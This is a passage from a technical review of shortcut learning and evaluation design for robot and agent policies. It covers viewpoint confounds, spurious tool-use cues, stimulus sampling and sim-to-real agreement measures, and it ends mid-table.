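The formula also treats variety in positions and variety in viewpoints alike, although they affect the shortcut differently. Suppose each half has one position and four equally likely viewpoints. $C$ is 4 bits and the normalised value is 1/2, but the viewpoint still determines the position, so a policy can ignore the instruction and make no mistakes in training. With four positions and one viewpoint per half, the value is again 1/2, but the viewpoint only narrows the position to four possibilities, so the policy also needs other information. If adding only viewpoints weakens a shortcut, the reason must be something the formula leaves out, such as the shortcut becoming harder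 to learn.

A second result covers halves that share some positions or viewpoints. Let $K$ be the sum, over both halves and both factors, of the probabilities of the shared values. It ranges from 0 if the halves share nothing to 4 if they share everything. Xing and colleagues give the bound

$$\bar{I}(u,v) \le \frac{4 - K}{C + 4 - K}$$

This bound does not hold in general. Its proof treats every shared value as uninformative, which is true if the value is equally common in both halves but may be false otherwise. For example, with two positions and two viewpoints, position A and viewpoint A might each occur independently in 90% of demonstrations in the first half and 10% in the second. The halves share every value, so the bound is zero. But position A appears from viewpoint A in 41% of all demonstrations, compared with 25% if the two were unrelated, and the normalised mutual information is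 about 0.32. Sharing values between the halves helps, but the frequency of each value in each half also matters.

### When more variety helped

Xing and colleagues tested three policies: Diffusion Policy, which receives only images; MiniVLA, a small vision-language-action model; and a pretrained π0. They widened the range of viewpoints in each half, moved the two ranges closer together, raised the number of bowl positions per half from one to as many as five, or interleaved the positions of the two halves on the table.

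These changes generally weakened the shortcut, and success with swapped pairings rose from zero. However, Diffusion Policy did not benefit from more bowl positions, probably because it receives no instruction. The policies stopped following the shortcut to the wrong place before they learned to complete the task, so success rates alone would not have shown the earlier change.

The effects of variety and distance are hard to separate here. The researchers widened the viewpoint ranges around fixed centres, so the gap between the ranges shrank. The test viewpoints also stayed fixed, so wider ranges could bring the training viewpoints closer to them.

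Adding viewpoints helped when they varied independently of the task, but hurt when they identified it. In the experiments above, any position in a half could appear from any viewpoint in that half. Xing and colleagues then raised the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 by giving each of the ten tasks its own, and MiniVLA's success with swapped pairings fell to zero. With one viewpoint for each group of five positions, the normalised mutual information between viewpoint and position is 4/(4.64 + 4), or about 0.46. It rises to 1 with a separate viewpoint for every position, because each then determines the other.

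### A third object seen by both cameras

The physical test used a robot arm, two cameras and the π0 policy. In 20 demonstrations, the left camera recorded the arm putting a tissue bag on a plate, and in another 20, the right camera recorded it doing the same with a snack bag. Both bags were always on the table, so the policy had to follow the instruction when the cameras were swapped.

| Training data | Degree of shortcut learning | Success with swapped cameras |
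|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 0.6 | 20% |
| With a third object recorded by both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| With artificial images from the other camera's viewpoint | 0.15 | 55% |

Each of the two swapped pairings had ten trials, so the standard error of the difference between the first two success rates is about 13 points. Luck therefore does not explain the 55-point improvement, but it could explain the 20-point difference between the two remedies.

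The left camera still never recorded the snack bag task, so what the policy learned from the third object must have carried over to the first two. If every pairing of object and camera had equally many demonstrations, the third object would lower the normalised mutual information from 1 to 0.4. The third object also added data, so a stricter comparison would have given the original policy the same number of extra demonstrations of the old pairings. These would probably have helped much less, because they would have left the correlation intact.

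### The same data with different models

Some models don't learn a shortcut even when the training set makes it available. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, repeated the viewpoint experiment with more models and three seeds for each. When the viewpoints differed most, MiniVLA, π0 and π0.5 attempted the wrong task in 99% to 100% of swapped episodes. SmolVLA, a smaller model, never attempted the wrong task, but it succeeded in only 10% of swapped episodes. Replacing its pretrained vision-language network with an earlier version raised its rate of wrong-task attempts to 45%, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points between seeds.

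Gerigk and colleagues also removed π0's shortcut without changing the demonstrations. They added a training objective that made the image features a less stable cue to the task, and the shortcut rate fell from 99% to 0%. A comparison of training sets therefore measures their effect only for the model and training method used.

A physical experiment compared two training sets of the same size. In one, only a cup's colour indicated whether the robot should put it on the left or the right. In the other, a towel in the background also indicated the side. The SmolVLA variant with the earlier network followed the misleading cue in 17.5% of swapped trials after training with colour alone, and in all of them after training with both cues. Each condition had only one trained policy, but the difference is large.

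### Variety in one factor can help with another

In *What Matters in Learning from Large-Scale Datasets for Robot Manipulation*, Saxena, Bronars and colleagues (2025) varied the factors in the training data one at a time. Their simulated robot had to open a drawer and put a bowl inside. Each policy learned from a few demonstrations of this target task and a large additional set that matched it in all factors but one. The researchers then added variety to one factor of the additional set and tested the policies on the same target task.

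| Mismatched factor | No additional set | Little variety | Varied cameras | Varied table textures | Varied object positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 17% | 43% | 90% | 43% | 30% |
| Object texture | 30% | 93% | 97% | 90% | 93% |
| Table texture | 43% | 67% | 80% | 83% | 70% |
| Object positions | 10% | 27% | 47% | 27% | 57% |

Varying the mismatched factor in training helped most when that factor was the camera or the object positions. A mismatch in object texture did little harm even without this variety. Varied cameras also raised success when the table texture or the object positions didn't match, perhaps because they showed the robot more backgrounds. Judging by the percentages, each cell probably covers 30 episodes, which would give differences a standard error of about 12 points. The gains of 47 points for cameras and 30 for object positions are therefore much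 more certain than the gain of about 17 for table textures.

### Planted cues for a language-model agent

The same design works without images. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted cues in the prompts of an agent that could call a web search tool or run Python code. The agent was built on a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers to 500 factual questions, which usually benefit from search, and 500 mathematics problems, which usually benefit from code.

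In each training run, Yang and colleagues added one cue, such as a label resembling a web-index entry, to all the factual questions. In the test, the agent received new mathematics problems with and without the cue. It did not need to search the web for these, so any extra searches when the cue was present indicate a shortcut. The harder problems came from DeepMath and the easier ones from GSM8K.

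| Cue in training | Searches on DeepMath, with and without cue | Searches on GSM8K, with and without cue |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to mark the final answer with tags | 23.4%, 1.7% | 9.5%, 0.0% |
| Web-index label | 22.6%, 2.7% | 40.1%, 0.9% |
| Reference tag | 9.5%, 1.8% | 21.3%, 1.2% |

The cues changed the search rate by at most 0.4 points before training, and by at most 1.8 points in an agent that had trained without them. These controls show that training with the cues made the search rate depend on them. On GSM8K, the web-index label raised the search rate by 39.2 points after training with it and by 1.4 points after training without it, a difference of 37.8 points.

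Yang and colleagues then added cues that suggest programming, such as the header of a Python notebook, to the mathematics problems instead. These cues led to little or no extra use of Python on factual questions. The agent's skill at each task may explain the contrast. During training, its accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but stayed between 45% and 50% on mathematics, so it may have learned to rely on search but not on Python.

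The programming cues might also have been weaker. To test this, the researchers added them to the factual questions, which the agent did learn to answer. Unneeded searches rose by at most 3.5 points, so a cue's meaning also matters. The researchers conclude that a shortcut forms only when the agent has learned to use the tool involved, and that it is stronger when the cue suggests that tool. The evidence about skill is limited because the experiment compares only two tools. A further experiment could vary skill for a single tool by training the agent on easier mathematics until it learned to use Python, then repeating the test.

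### How reliable the cue has to be

Yang and colleagues also varied how often the answer-tag instruction predicted the right tool. In one setting, search was the right tool for 80% of the training questions with that instruction.

| Cue's reliability in training | Extra searches on DeepMath (points) | Extra searches on GSM8K (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
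| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

They conclude that the shortcut largely disappears below about 80%. In these results, the drop falls between 80% and 70%. Its location is uncertain because each row comes from one training run with one cue. Still, all three runs above the drop show a clear shortcut and the three below it do not, which is reasonable evidence that reliability matters.

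In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of levels changed what most agents learned, whereas here the shortcut persisted when 20% of the cued questions were exceptions. This may be because an agent that runs past the coin loses its reward, while one that searches needlessly can ignore the result and still answer correctly. When Yang and colleagues subtracted 0.5 from the reward for every tool call that another language model judged unnecessary, the cue's effect on searches fell to at most 0.3 points, even when the cue was 100% reliable.

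### What to keep equal between training sets

Training sets that differ in variety often differ in size too. Xing and colleagues used 200 demonstrations for each bowl position and a fixed number of training steps. Raising the number of positions per half from one to five therefore raised the total from 400 demonstrations to 2,000, and the model trained on each demonstration a fifth as often. The table shows this choice and two alternatives, using MiniVLA's 10,000 training steps.

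| Training set | Total demonstrations | Demonstrations per position | Training steps | Practice per demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two positions | 400 | 200 | 10,000 | 1 |
| Ten positions, as in the experiment | 2,000 | 200 | 10,000 | 1/5 |
| Ten positions, same total | 400 | 40 | 10,000 | 1 |
| Ten positions, longer training | 2,000 | 200 | 50,000 | 1 |

No version with ten positions matches the first row in every column. If the total stays the same, the policy may fail because it has too few examples of each position. If training runs longer, the policy may do better simply because it has had more practice. If ten positions beat two under all three arrangements, variety is the most plausible explanation.

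In *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024) trained agents on recordings of Procgen games and varied the amount of data separately from the number of levels it covered. Raising the number of levels from 200 to 100,000, with the recordings fixed at one million game steps in total, clearly improved scores on new levels. Raising the total from one million to ten million steps, with the number of levels fixed at 200, helped only slightly.

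Fixing the total number of steps reduced the average recording from 5,000 steps per level to 10. The demonstrators also differed, because the researchers trained a separate one on each set of levels, and one that had practised on 100,000 levels may have played differently from one that had practised on 200. The agents' scores on their own training levels stayed similar, so a difference in the demonstrators' skill is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

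Another approach is to give every condition so much data that more would not help. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) summarises a robot study in which performance levelled off at about 50 demonstrations for each pair of environment and object, whether there were 8, 16 or 32 pairs. Beyond that point, differences in the number of demonstrations should matter little. Researchers would have to find that point again for a different task or model.

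Varying the camera position adds another complication, because each new demonstration usually changes the starting state too. *Do You Know Where Your Camera Is?* (2025) describes recording every demonstration with three cameras and replacing one of them before the next demonstration. Each starting state then appears from three viewpoints, and most viewpoints appear with more than one starting state.

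Skill is the hardest thing to keep equal across training conditions. Varied training sets are often harder to learn, as in Hill and colleagues' negation experiment, where training accuracy fell from 100% to 91% as the number of objects grew. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) reports the same pattern in games, where training on more levels raised scores on new levels but tended to lower them on the training levels. An agent that has barely learned its task may show no shortcut because it hasn't learned any reliable behaviour.

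Researchers can instead train every agent until it reaches the same success rate, as Deitke and colleagues did with their 80% target in ProcTHOR. But agents with harder training sets then get more practice, which can itself change what an agent depends on, as it apparently did for PPO with colour augmentation in the matched houses. If researchers save each agent at several points in training, they can compare the agents both after equal practice and at equal skill, without training new ones.

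## What is lost when scenes are made identical

Matching scenes makes a drop in performance easier to explain, but it removes much of the variation between real homes. A household robot will encounter many kinds of fridges, floors and windows, so a result from a few nearly identical houses may not hold in other homes. This is a problem of external validity, the extent to which an experimental result holds outside the scenes, objects and agents tested.

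Psychologists face the same trade-off. Researchers who study how people respond to faces often edit the photographs to remove facial hair and other oddities. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, point out that this makes an effect easier to detect but that the result may not apply to unedited faces.

With trained agents, it also matters whether a control applies to training or only to the test. If only the test houses share one model of fridge, the result applies only to that fridge, but the agent itself is unchanged. If the training houses share it too, the agent never has to learn what other fridges look like.

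### The cost of each control

The first four controls in the table come from the wall-colour study by Hoftijzer and colleagues. The last comes from the matched houses in *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content*, where each agent had one goal object in one place.

| Control | Confound it removes | Real variation it removes |
|---|---|---|
| One asset per object type | Unfamiliar or differently shaped objects | Different models of fridge, sofa or bed |
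| Uniform materials | Floors and ceilings that change along with the walls | Different floors and wallpapers in rooms of the same type |
| No windows | Landmarks, and daylight that alters how the walls look | Daylight, glare and views outside |
| Few layouts | Routes that differ in length and difficulty | Corridors, open-plan rooms, larger and smaller homes |
| A single goal | Targets that differ in size and visibility | Requests for different objects in different places |

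Each control could make an agent look more fragile or less fragile than it would be elsewhere.

ProcTHOR's library has about 15 assets per object category on average, so using only one per category discards most of the variety even within the simulator. An agent that recognises just one model of fridge will look less fragile than it is, because the test never includes another model. In the matched houses, the standard agent often failed when a different model replaced its goal object. Using one asset could also exaggerate the effect of a repaint, since an agent trained with many fridges might recognise a fridge whatever the wall colour.

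Uniform materials probably make agents look more fragile when a scene is repainted. In the platform game built by Cherepanov and colleagues, agents trained on a plain black background coped far worse with new colours than agents trained on three colours. But uniform floors can also hide a weakness. If the kitchen floor stays the same when the walls change, an agent that relies on the floor will seem to cope well with redecoration.

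Removing the windows leaves wall colour as one of the few large features in view, which may make an agent more likely to rely on it. The test also cannot detect sensitivity to daylight. This may be a serious omission, since a new sky clearly reduced the standard agent's performance in the matched houses.

When there are few layouts, an agent can use painted surfaces as landmarks, so repainting them may harm it more than it would harm an agent used to finding its way in new places. Small houses have the opposite effect because an agent is more likely to succeed in them by chance. An agent that picks a room at random and searches it thoroughly will find the fridge in a third of three-room houses but only a tenth of ten-room houses.

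A single fixed goal lets the agent memorise where to go. This might partly explain why clutter did no harm in the matched houses. An agent heading for a remembered bed can ignore a few extra objects on the furniture, whereas an agent looking for a kettle would have to tell the kettle apart from those objects. A repaint could harm the agent with the fixed goal more than usual, because it would remove the agent's landmarks.

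Neither study compared agents trained with and without one of these controls, so neither measured how large these possible biases are. To measure how much is lost by using a single fridge, for example, researchers could train one group of agents with one fridge model and another group with 15, then test both groups on the same repaints in houses with a fridge they both saw in training.

### A result that belongs to one repaint

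In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark criticised studies of language that tested many people on a few words and then drew conclusions about words in general. The statistics in these studies showed that a result would probably hold for other people, but not that it would hold for other words. Judd, Westfall and Kenny extended this argument to any experiment in which people respond to a sample of things, such as faces or pictures. If researchers don't account for how those things vary, they will too often find an effect where none exists.

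*Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* (Wells and Windschitl, 1999) describes research on witnesses in which some studies had found that jurors believe children less than adults, and others had found the opposite. Most had used a single child and a single adult reading the same script. When Wells and two colleagues used 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults, credibility varied far more within each age group than between groups. The earlier studies had mostly measured whether one particular child was more convincing than one particular adult.

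Wells and Windschitl distinguish between a stimulus that stays the same in all conditions and one that is itself the manipulation. Hoftijzer and colleagues used the same model of chair before and after each repaint, so the chair cannot explain the drop in success, although the drop might have been different with another chair. The repaint is the manipulation, and using only one makes a failure hard to interpret. If an experimenter replaces grey walls with one striped wallpaper, the agent may fail because the walls are unfamiliar, because the stripes look like a door frame, or because a white fridge is hard to see against them. The experiment would then be a poor test of "new wall surfaces" even for that house.

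The size of this problem depends on how much materials differ in their effects. Suppose an experimenter wants to know an agent's average success rate over all the materials that might cover the walls of a house. Let $\sigma_m$ be the standard deviation of the agent's true success rate between materials, and $\sigma_e$ the standard deviation of single outcomes with the same material. If the experimenter picks $m$ materials at random and runs $n$ independent episodes with each, the average success rate has variance

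$$\frac{\sigma_m^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{mn}$$

Running more episodes per material shrinks only the second term, so the standard error cannot go below the square root of the first term. The table uses $\sigma_m = 0.2$ and $\sigma_e^2 = 0.25$, which is the largest possible variance for a success-or-failure outcome.

| Materials | Episodes per material | Standard error | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
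| 1 | 25 | 0.224 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.201 | 0.200 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.065 | 0.063 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.025 | 0.020 |

Running 40 times as many episodes with one material hardly reduces the standard error, but spreading the same 1,000 episodes over ten materials cuts it by two thirds.

A standard deviation of 0.2 is realistic, because the average losses in the five repainted houses have a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points, although this mixes differences between repaints with differences between houses. Average success with new surfaces had a standard deviation of only 2 points between training seeds. This gives a standard error of about 1 point, but it describes only how the result would vary with new seeds in the same five repainted houses. If the houses and their repaints are treated as a sample, the standard error of the 28-point average loss is 20/√5, or about 9 points, and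 the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 53 points. New surfaces probably reduce success on average in houses like these, but the size of the reduction is very uncertain.

The minimum standard error also limits which effects an experiment can detect. If repaints lower scores by 10 points on average, with a standard deviation of 20, an experiment with four repaints has a standard error of at least 10 points, so the average loss is at most one standard error from zero. Sixteen repaints would reduce the minimum standard error to 5 points.

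Two or three examples of each kind are often too few. Suppose an experimenter compares two plain paints with two patterned wallpapers, and pattern makes no difference in general. By the reasoning Wells and Windschitl apply to pairs of witnesses, there is still a one-in-three chance that both materials of one kind will be harder for the agent than both of the other. With five of each kind, the chance of this falls below 1%.

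A comparison can even get the direction of a difference wrong. Wells and Windschitl consider two groups that differ but whose evenly spread scores overlap by half. If an experimenter picks one member of each group at random, the pair has about an 11% chance of showing the opposite of the true difference. Running more episodes with the same pair would only make the wrong result look more certain.

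An experimenter could instead choose one typical repaint, but identifying it usually means testing many. Wells and Windschitl also suggest matching stimuli on relevant properties. The obvious property to match is how much a repaint shifts the colours in the image, but in the matched houses the size of that shift did not reliably predict which repaints did the most harm. Two repaints with equal colour shifts could therefore differ greatly in difficulty.

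When a study tests only one example of a category, researchers easily overlook this if the report names only the category. Wells and Windschitl emailed psychologists an account of an invented study in which one man and one woman asked strangers for directions. When the account called them "the male accomplice" and "the female accomplice", fewer than 15% of faculty members objected that the study had used only one of each. When it called them Frank Miller and Judy Tendore, 63% did. Similarly, a paper that reports a drop in performance "with the striped blue wallpaper", rather than "with new surfaces", would make it easier to notice that only one new surface was tested.

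### Cues that go together in real homes

If the experimenter assigns materials to rooms at random, sampling more materials does not make the scenes realistic. The psychologist Egon Brunswik argued in the 1940s and 1950s that researchers should sample situations as carefully as they sample people. In a study he published in 1944, a student went about her ordinary day and, when interrupted at irregular times, estimated the size of whatever she was looking at. She saw the objects at their natural distances and in their natural lighting and surroundings. This approach, which Brunswik called representative design, keeps the correlations between cues found in the environment to which the result should apply.

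His argument bears directly on what counts as a shortcut. Real kitchens do tend to have tiled floors. Suppose that 80% of kitchens and 20% of other rooms are tiled, and that a home has five rooms, one of them a kitchen (invented numbers). If the agent sees tiles through a doorway, the probability that the room is the kitchen is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.2} = 0.5$$

Without tiles, the probability is only about 6%. An agent looking for a fridge should therefore try tiled rooms first. A conflict test that puts the tiles in the bedroom would mislead this agent, even though its habit saves time in most homes.

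The agent's first choice of room matters less than what it does next. If it looks into the tiled bedroom, sees no fridge and moves on, it has lost only a few steps. If it gives up there, it has treated the tiles as a substitute for the fridge. A conflict test should therefore also record whether the agent recovers from a wrong choice. The short failed episodes in the wall-colour study suggest that those agents often did not.

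Hoftijzer and colleagues also think efficient navigation depends on knowing which objects are usually found in which rooms. In their example, an agent that learns that pillows are usually on beds will sensibly search the bedroom first, but it may never look at the living-room sofa. But the experimenters invented the link between red walls and kitchens. Brunswik would object that wall colour seldom predicts the room perfectly in real homes, so the agents' dependence on it may be unusually strong.

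A representative sample of homes would show how often an agent finds the fridge in practice, but it would make the causes of failure hard to separate. If tiled floors and white walls have a correlation of 0.9 across rooms, regression estimates of their separate effects have 1/(1 − 0.9²), or about 5.3, times the variance they would have if the two features were uncorrelated. The experimenter would need about five times as many scenes for the same precision. If all tiled rooms had white walls and no others did, the two effects could not be separated with any number of scenes.

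### Showing that something can happen

In his 1983 article *In Defense of External Invalidity*, the psychologist Douglas Mook argued that many artificial experiments test whether something can happen, not how often it does. In one of his examples, Harry Harlow gave infant monkeys two artificial mothers, one made of bare wire and one covered in soft cloth. The monkeys preferred the cloth mother even when only the wire one gave milk. This result counted against the theory that infants become attached to whatever feeds them, even though the setup does not occur in the wild.

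The wall-colour study supports a similar claim. Hoftijzer and colleagues showed that rewarding an agent for reaching fridges can teach it to look for red walls. A single set of houses is enough to refute the general expectation that the agent would learn to look for fridges, or at least for kitchens, even though few homes have colour-coded rooms. The argument requires that nothing else changed with the paint, so it depends on the same controls that make the houses unrealistic.

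Smith and Little (2018) make a related case for tightly controlled experiments in psychology, arguing in *Small is beautiful* that larger samples of people cannot make up for weak measurement, weak theory or poor control of error. Similarly, if the furniture moved whenever the paint changed, testing a hundred repaints would not separate the effect of the paint from that of the furniture.

Mook's defence does not cover claims about the size, frequency or rank of an effect. The 38-point drop in the wall-colour study is the loss for those agents in those houses. The finding that new surfaces do more harm than new lighting depends on which surfaces and lights the researchers chose. Brunswik's objection applies to both findings if anyone uses them to predict results in ordinary homes. Cherepanov and colleagues accept a similar limit for their game. They describe its visual changes as stylised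 and present the benchmark as a diagnostic tool rather than a stand-in for real-world tasks. They also suggest adding tests that give up some control for more realism.

Even if a shortcut can form, ordinary training sets may not contain the regularities that produce it. Researchers could partly check this without training an agent, by using a program to measure how strongly wall colour, floor material or any other property listed in ProcTHOR's house files predicts the type of room. A strong link would make the wall-colour result more relevant to agents trained on those houses.

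### Designs between the two extremes

One way to keep the comparison controlled while sampling more widely is to build several matched sets. Within each set only one factor changes, but the sets differ in layout, furniture and materials. It helps to use the same materials in more than one house, because the results can then separate a difficult repaint from a difficult house. In this invented example, the numbers are changes in success rate, in percentage points:

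| | Grey plaster | Striped wallpaper |
|---|---|---|
| House 1 | −10 | −30 |
| House 2 | −40 | −60 |

If an experiment tested only one repaint per house, such as plaster in house 1 and wallpaper in house 2, the losses would be 10 and 60 points, with no way to tell what caused the 50-point difference. The full table shows that 30 of those points come from the house and 20 from the wallpaper.

An experimenter can use more materials without running more episodes. Judd and colleagues show that an experiment has more statistical power if each person responds to a different set of stimuli than if everyone responds to the same set. With five training seeds, for example, each seed could get its own repaint. If the standard deviation between repaints is 20 points, this lowers the floor on the standard error from 20 points to about 9. To keep comparisons between agent types fair, the first seed of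 every type should get the first repaint, the second seed the second repaint, and so on.

The same principle applies to replications by other groups. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends using new stimuli, and often more of them, in case the original result was due to quirks of the first set. Retraining agents with the same red, green and blue walls would show whether the wall-colour result depends on the training seed. Using orange, grey and white walls in other houses would also test whether it depends on the colours and layouts.

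A second approach varies the nuisance factors (the properties not under study) from house to house but keeps them the same in both conditions. The experimenter generates a house with random furniture, windows and lighting, tests the agent in it, repaints the walls, and tests the agent again from the same starting positions. The experimenter then repeats this in other random houses. Furniture and windows vary as they might between homes, but they cannot explain the average difference between the two conditions.

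Testing the same houses twice is also much more precise than using separate houses. Suppose the agent's success rate before the repaint varies between houses with a standard deviation of 25 points, and the loss from the repaint varies independently with a standard deviation of 10. With 100 houses tested before and after, the standard error of the average loss is 10/√100, or 1 point, if we ignore luck within each house. With 100 houses before and a different 100 after, it is

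$$\sqrt{\frac{25^2 + (25^2 + 10^2)}{100}} \approx 3.7 \text{ points}$$

Matching that precision with separate houses would take 1,350 houses in each condition.

Hoftijzer and colleagues added small random variations to the agent's movements. Each forward step averaged 0.25 metres with a standard deviation of 5 millimetres, and each turn averaged 30° with a standard deviation of half a degree. This made the agent move a little more like a physical robot without favouring any wall colour. With larger nuisance factors, the average loss can hide important differences. An agent might lose 60 points in rooms without windows and nothing in rooms with them, giving an average loss of 30 points if the two are equally common. The experimenter should record the nuisance settings of every house and check whether the loss depends on them.

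The third approach starts with a realistic scene and edits one factor. In a detailed artist-made house, this can be as simple as changing the wall material and leaving the windows, clutter and mixed furniture alone. The natural links between the other cues remain, so the test shows how much wall colour matters to an agent that can also use everything else in the room.

Editing is harder when the scene is a scan of a real building. Hoftijzer and colleagues mention image-generating models that can alter individual camera frames, but describe them as slow, expensive and error-prone. Their errors may introduce confounds. If the model edits each frame separately, the same wall may change shade as the agent turns. The model may also blur the edge of a fridge or leave the old wall's reflected colour on the ceiling.

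A sham edit can reveal this problem. The experimenter puts every frame through the same model but asks for the original wall colour. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the agent succeeds in 70% of episodes with untouched images, 64% after the sham edit and 45% after the walls change colour. The editing process then accounts for 6 points of the 25-point drop and the new colour for the other 19, as long as the model makes similar errors whichever colour it produces.

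## Checks against physical robots and more realistic scenes

A single-factor result from a simulator is useful for a physical robot only if the same change has a similar effect on the robot. To check this, researchers test the same policies under the same changes in the simulator and on the robot, then compare the scores. Most of these comparisons use robot arms, because a tabletop scene is much easier to change than a house.

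### Measures of agreement

Suppose four policies attempt the same tasks on a robot and in two simulators (invented numbers):

| Policy | Robot | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| B | 60% | 30% | 50% |
| C | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| D | 20% | 10% | 10% |

The Pearson correlation measures how closely simulated and physical success follow a rising straight line. It is 1 for a perfect line and 0 if there is no linear relationship. Here it is 0.92 for simulator 1 and 0.84 for simulator 2. The Spearman correlation applies the same calculation to the policies' ranks. It is 0.8 for both simulators, because each reverses the order of one pair of policies that are next to each other in the physical ranking.

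The two swaps are not equally serious. Simulator 1 reverses B and C, which are 10 points apart on the robot. Simulator 2 reverses A and B, which are 20 points apart, and so picks the wrong winner. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) introduced a measure that takes this into account, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). For each policy, we find the others that the simulator puts on the wrong side of it and take the largest of the physical gaps. We then average over the policies:

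$$\mathrm{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{j}\; |R_i - R_j| \times v_{ij}$$

Here $R_i$ is the physical success rate of policy $i$, and $v_{ij}$ is 1 if the simulator reverses the order of policies $i$ and $j$ and 0 otherwise. A simulator that reverses no pairs scores 0. Simulator 1 scores (0 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0)/4 = 0.05, and simulator 2 scores (0.20 + 0.20 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.10.

None of these measures requires simulated and physical success rates to match. Both simulators understate physical success by 20 points on average, and adding 20 points to every simulated rate would leave every score unchanged. Correlations also depend on which policies the researchers include. Without policy D, simulator 2's Pearson correlation falls from 0.84 to 0.33, so one very weak policy can make a simulator look reliable.

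The same measures can compare factors, using one policy's success rates under several changes. But a simulator that ranks policies correctly can still rank factors wrongly, as in this invented example:

| | Robot, camera moved | Robot, new table texture | Simulator, camera moved | Simulator, new table texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 70% | 40% | 40% | 70% |
| Policy B | 50% | 20% | 20% | 50% |

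Policy A beats policy B by 20 points in every column, so the better policy is the same in the simulator and on the robot. But a new texture hurts performance more than a moved camera does on the robot, and less in the simulator. This can happen whenever a simulator makes one kind of change too hard or too easy for all policies.

### SIMPLER and REALM

The 2024 paper that introduced MMRV, *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, also introduced SIMPLER, a collection of simulated copies of common robot set-ups. According to its abstract, the researchers made over 1,500 paired evaluations with two robots and eight families of tasks, and found a strong correlation between simulated and physical performance. They also tested how two versions of one policy, trained with and without image augmentation, performed when the scene changed. The effects in simulation matched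 those on physical robots well, which is early evidence that single-factor results can carry over to them.

According to *Sim-as-eval* (2026), a set of reading notes on this literature, the SIMPLER researchers made their images realistic by pasting the simulated arm and objects over photographs of the real workspace. On one robot's tasks, this gave a Pearson correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.78 for an average over many fully simulated scenes. The notes also report that in a later project, AutoEval, a policy that had not been part of SIMPLER's checks failed all 50 attempts at a simulated sink task but succeeded in 47 of 50 on the robot. A simulator that is accurate for some policies may therefore be very inaccurate for another.

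Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues (2025), in *REALM*, built a simulator with many more single-factor tests. It copies DROID, a widely used robot-arm platform, and offers 15 changes:

| What the change affects | Changes |
|---|---|
| Image | Blur and contrast; distractors; camera viewpoint; lighting |
| Instruction | Describing an object by its properties; similar verbs; spatial relations; human needs; facts about the world |
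| Movement | Mass of the object |
| Image and movement | Position of the object; its size and shape |
| Instruction and movement | A different familiar object; a different skill |
| All three | An unfamiliar object |

A simulated arm can respond to the same commands differently from a real one. If it tends to overshoot, for example, a small change in an object's position might look more harmful than it is. Sedlacek and colleagues therefore rebuilt the robot's controller in the simulator and adjusted 14 numbers for friction and inertia in the joints. They replayed three recorded movements of the real arm and searched for the values that minimised

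$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{3}\sum_{t} \left\lVert q^{\text{real}}_{i,t} - q^{\text{sim}}_{i,t} \right\rVert^2$$

where $q_{i,t}$ is the list of the arm's seven joint angles at step $t$ of movement $i$. The simulated arm then followed the recorded paths much more closely. The fit covers only the arm's own motion, so it does not guarantee that a cup slips or tips over as a real one would.

For the physical check, Sedlacek and colleagues ran three policies on seven tasks under five of the 15 changes. This produced nearly 800 pairs of physical and simulated attempts, but only six to eight for each combination of policy, task and condition. They scored partial progress, which provides more information per attempt than success alone. Putting an object in a box has five stages (reach, grasp, lift, move close and place inside), so an attempt that fails after the lift scores 0.6.

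Simulated and physical progress were strongly correlated, both overall and under each change (p < 0.001 for each), and MMRV was low. The p-values show only that the correlations are not zero. If each test used about 130 separate pairs, a correlation of 0.3 would have given p < 0.001. The closeness of the simulated scores to the physical ones is more informative, because a simulator that exaggerated the effect of one factor would have produced scores well below the robot's for that factor.

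Only five of the 15 changes were checked against physical robots. All five were visual or behavioural, so the check provides little evidence about reworded instructions.

Sedlacek and colleagues then ranked all 15 changes in simulation, using 25 attempts for each combination of policy, task and change. An unfamiliar object had the largest effect, followed by a new object position and distractors. Lighting and blur had the smallest effects. Their measure is the root mean square of the changes in average progress, so it counts improvements as well as losses. Some visual changes improved progress, especially new camera viewpoints.

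Squaring the changes in progress also prevents random variation from cancelling out. If progress varies between attempts with a standard deviation of 0.35, the difference between two averages of 25 attempts has a standard error of about 0.10, so a change with no effect would score about 0.10. The purely visual changes scored 0.12 or more, so the mildest of them may have had very little effect.

### Three simulators against one robot

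*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) gives the most direct test of whether simulators rank factors correctly. The researchers tested five policies on nine tabletop tasks, using a DROID robot and the simulators REALM, SIMPLER and VLA-Arena. They changed the images, the layout, the instruction or the object handled.

For each policy, they rescaled the success rates so that the least harmful change scores 0 and the most harmful scores 1. If $S_d$ is the policy's success rate under change $d$, the score is

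$$I_d = \frac{S_{\max} - S_d}{S_{\max} - S_{\min}}$$

where $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ are the policy's highest and lowest success rates across the changes. The table averages these scores over the five policies. The last column gives the average Spearman correlation between each simulator's ranking of the policies and the robot's.

| | Images | Layout | Instructions | Unfamiliar object | Agreement on policies |
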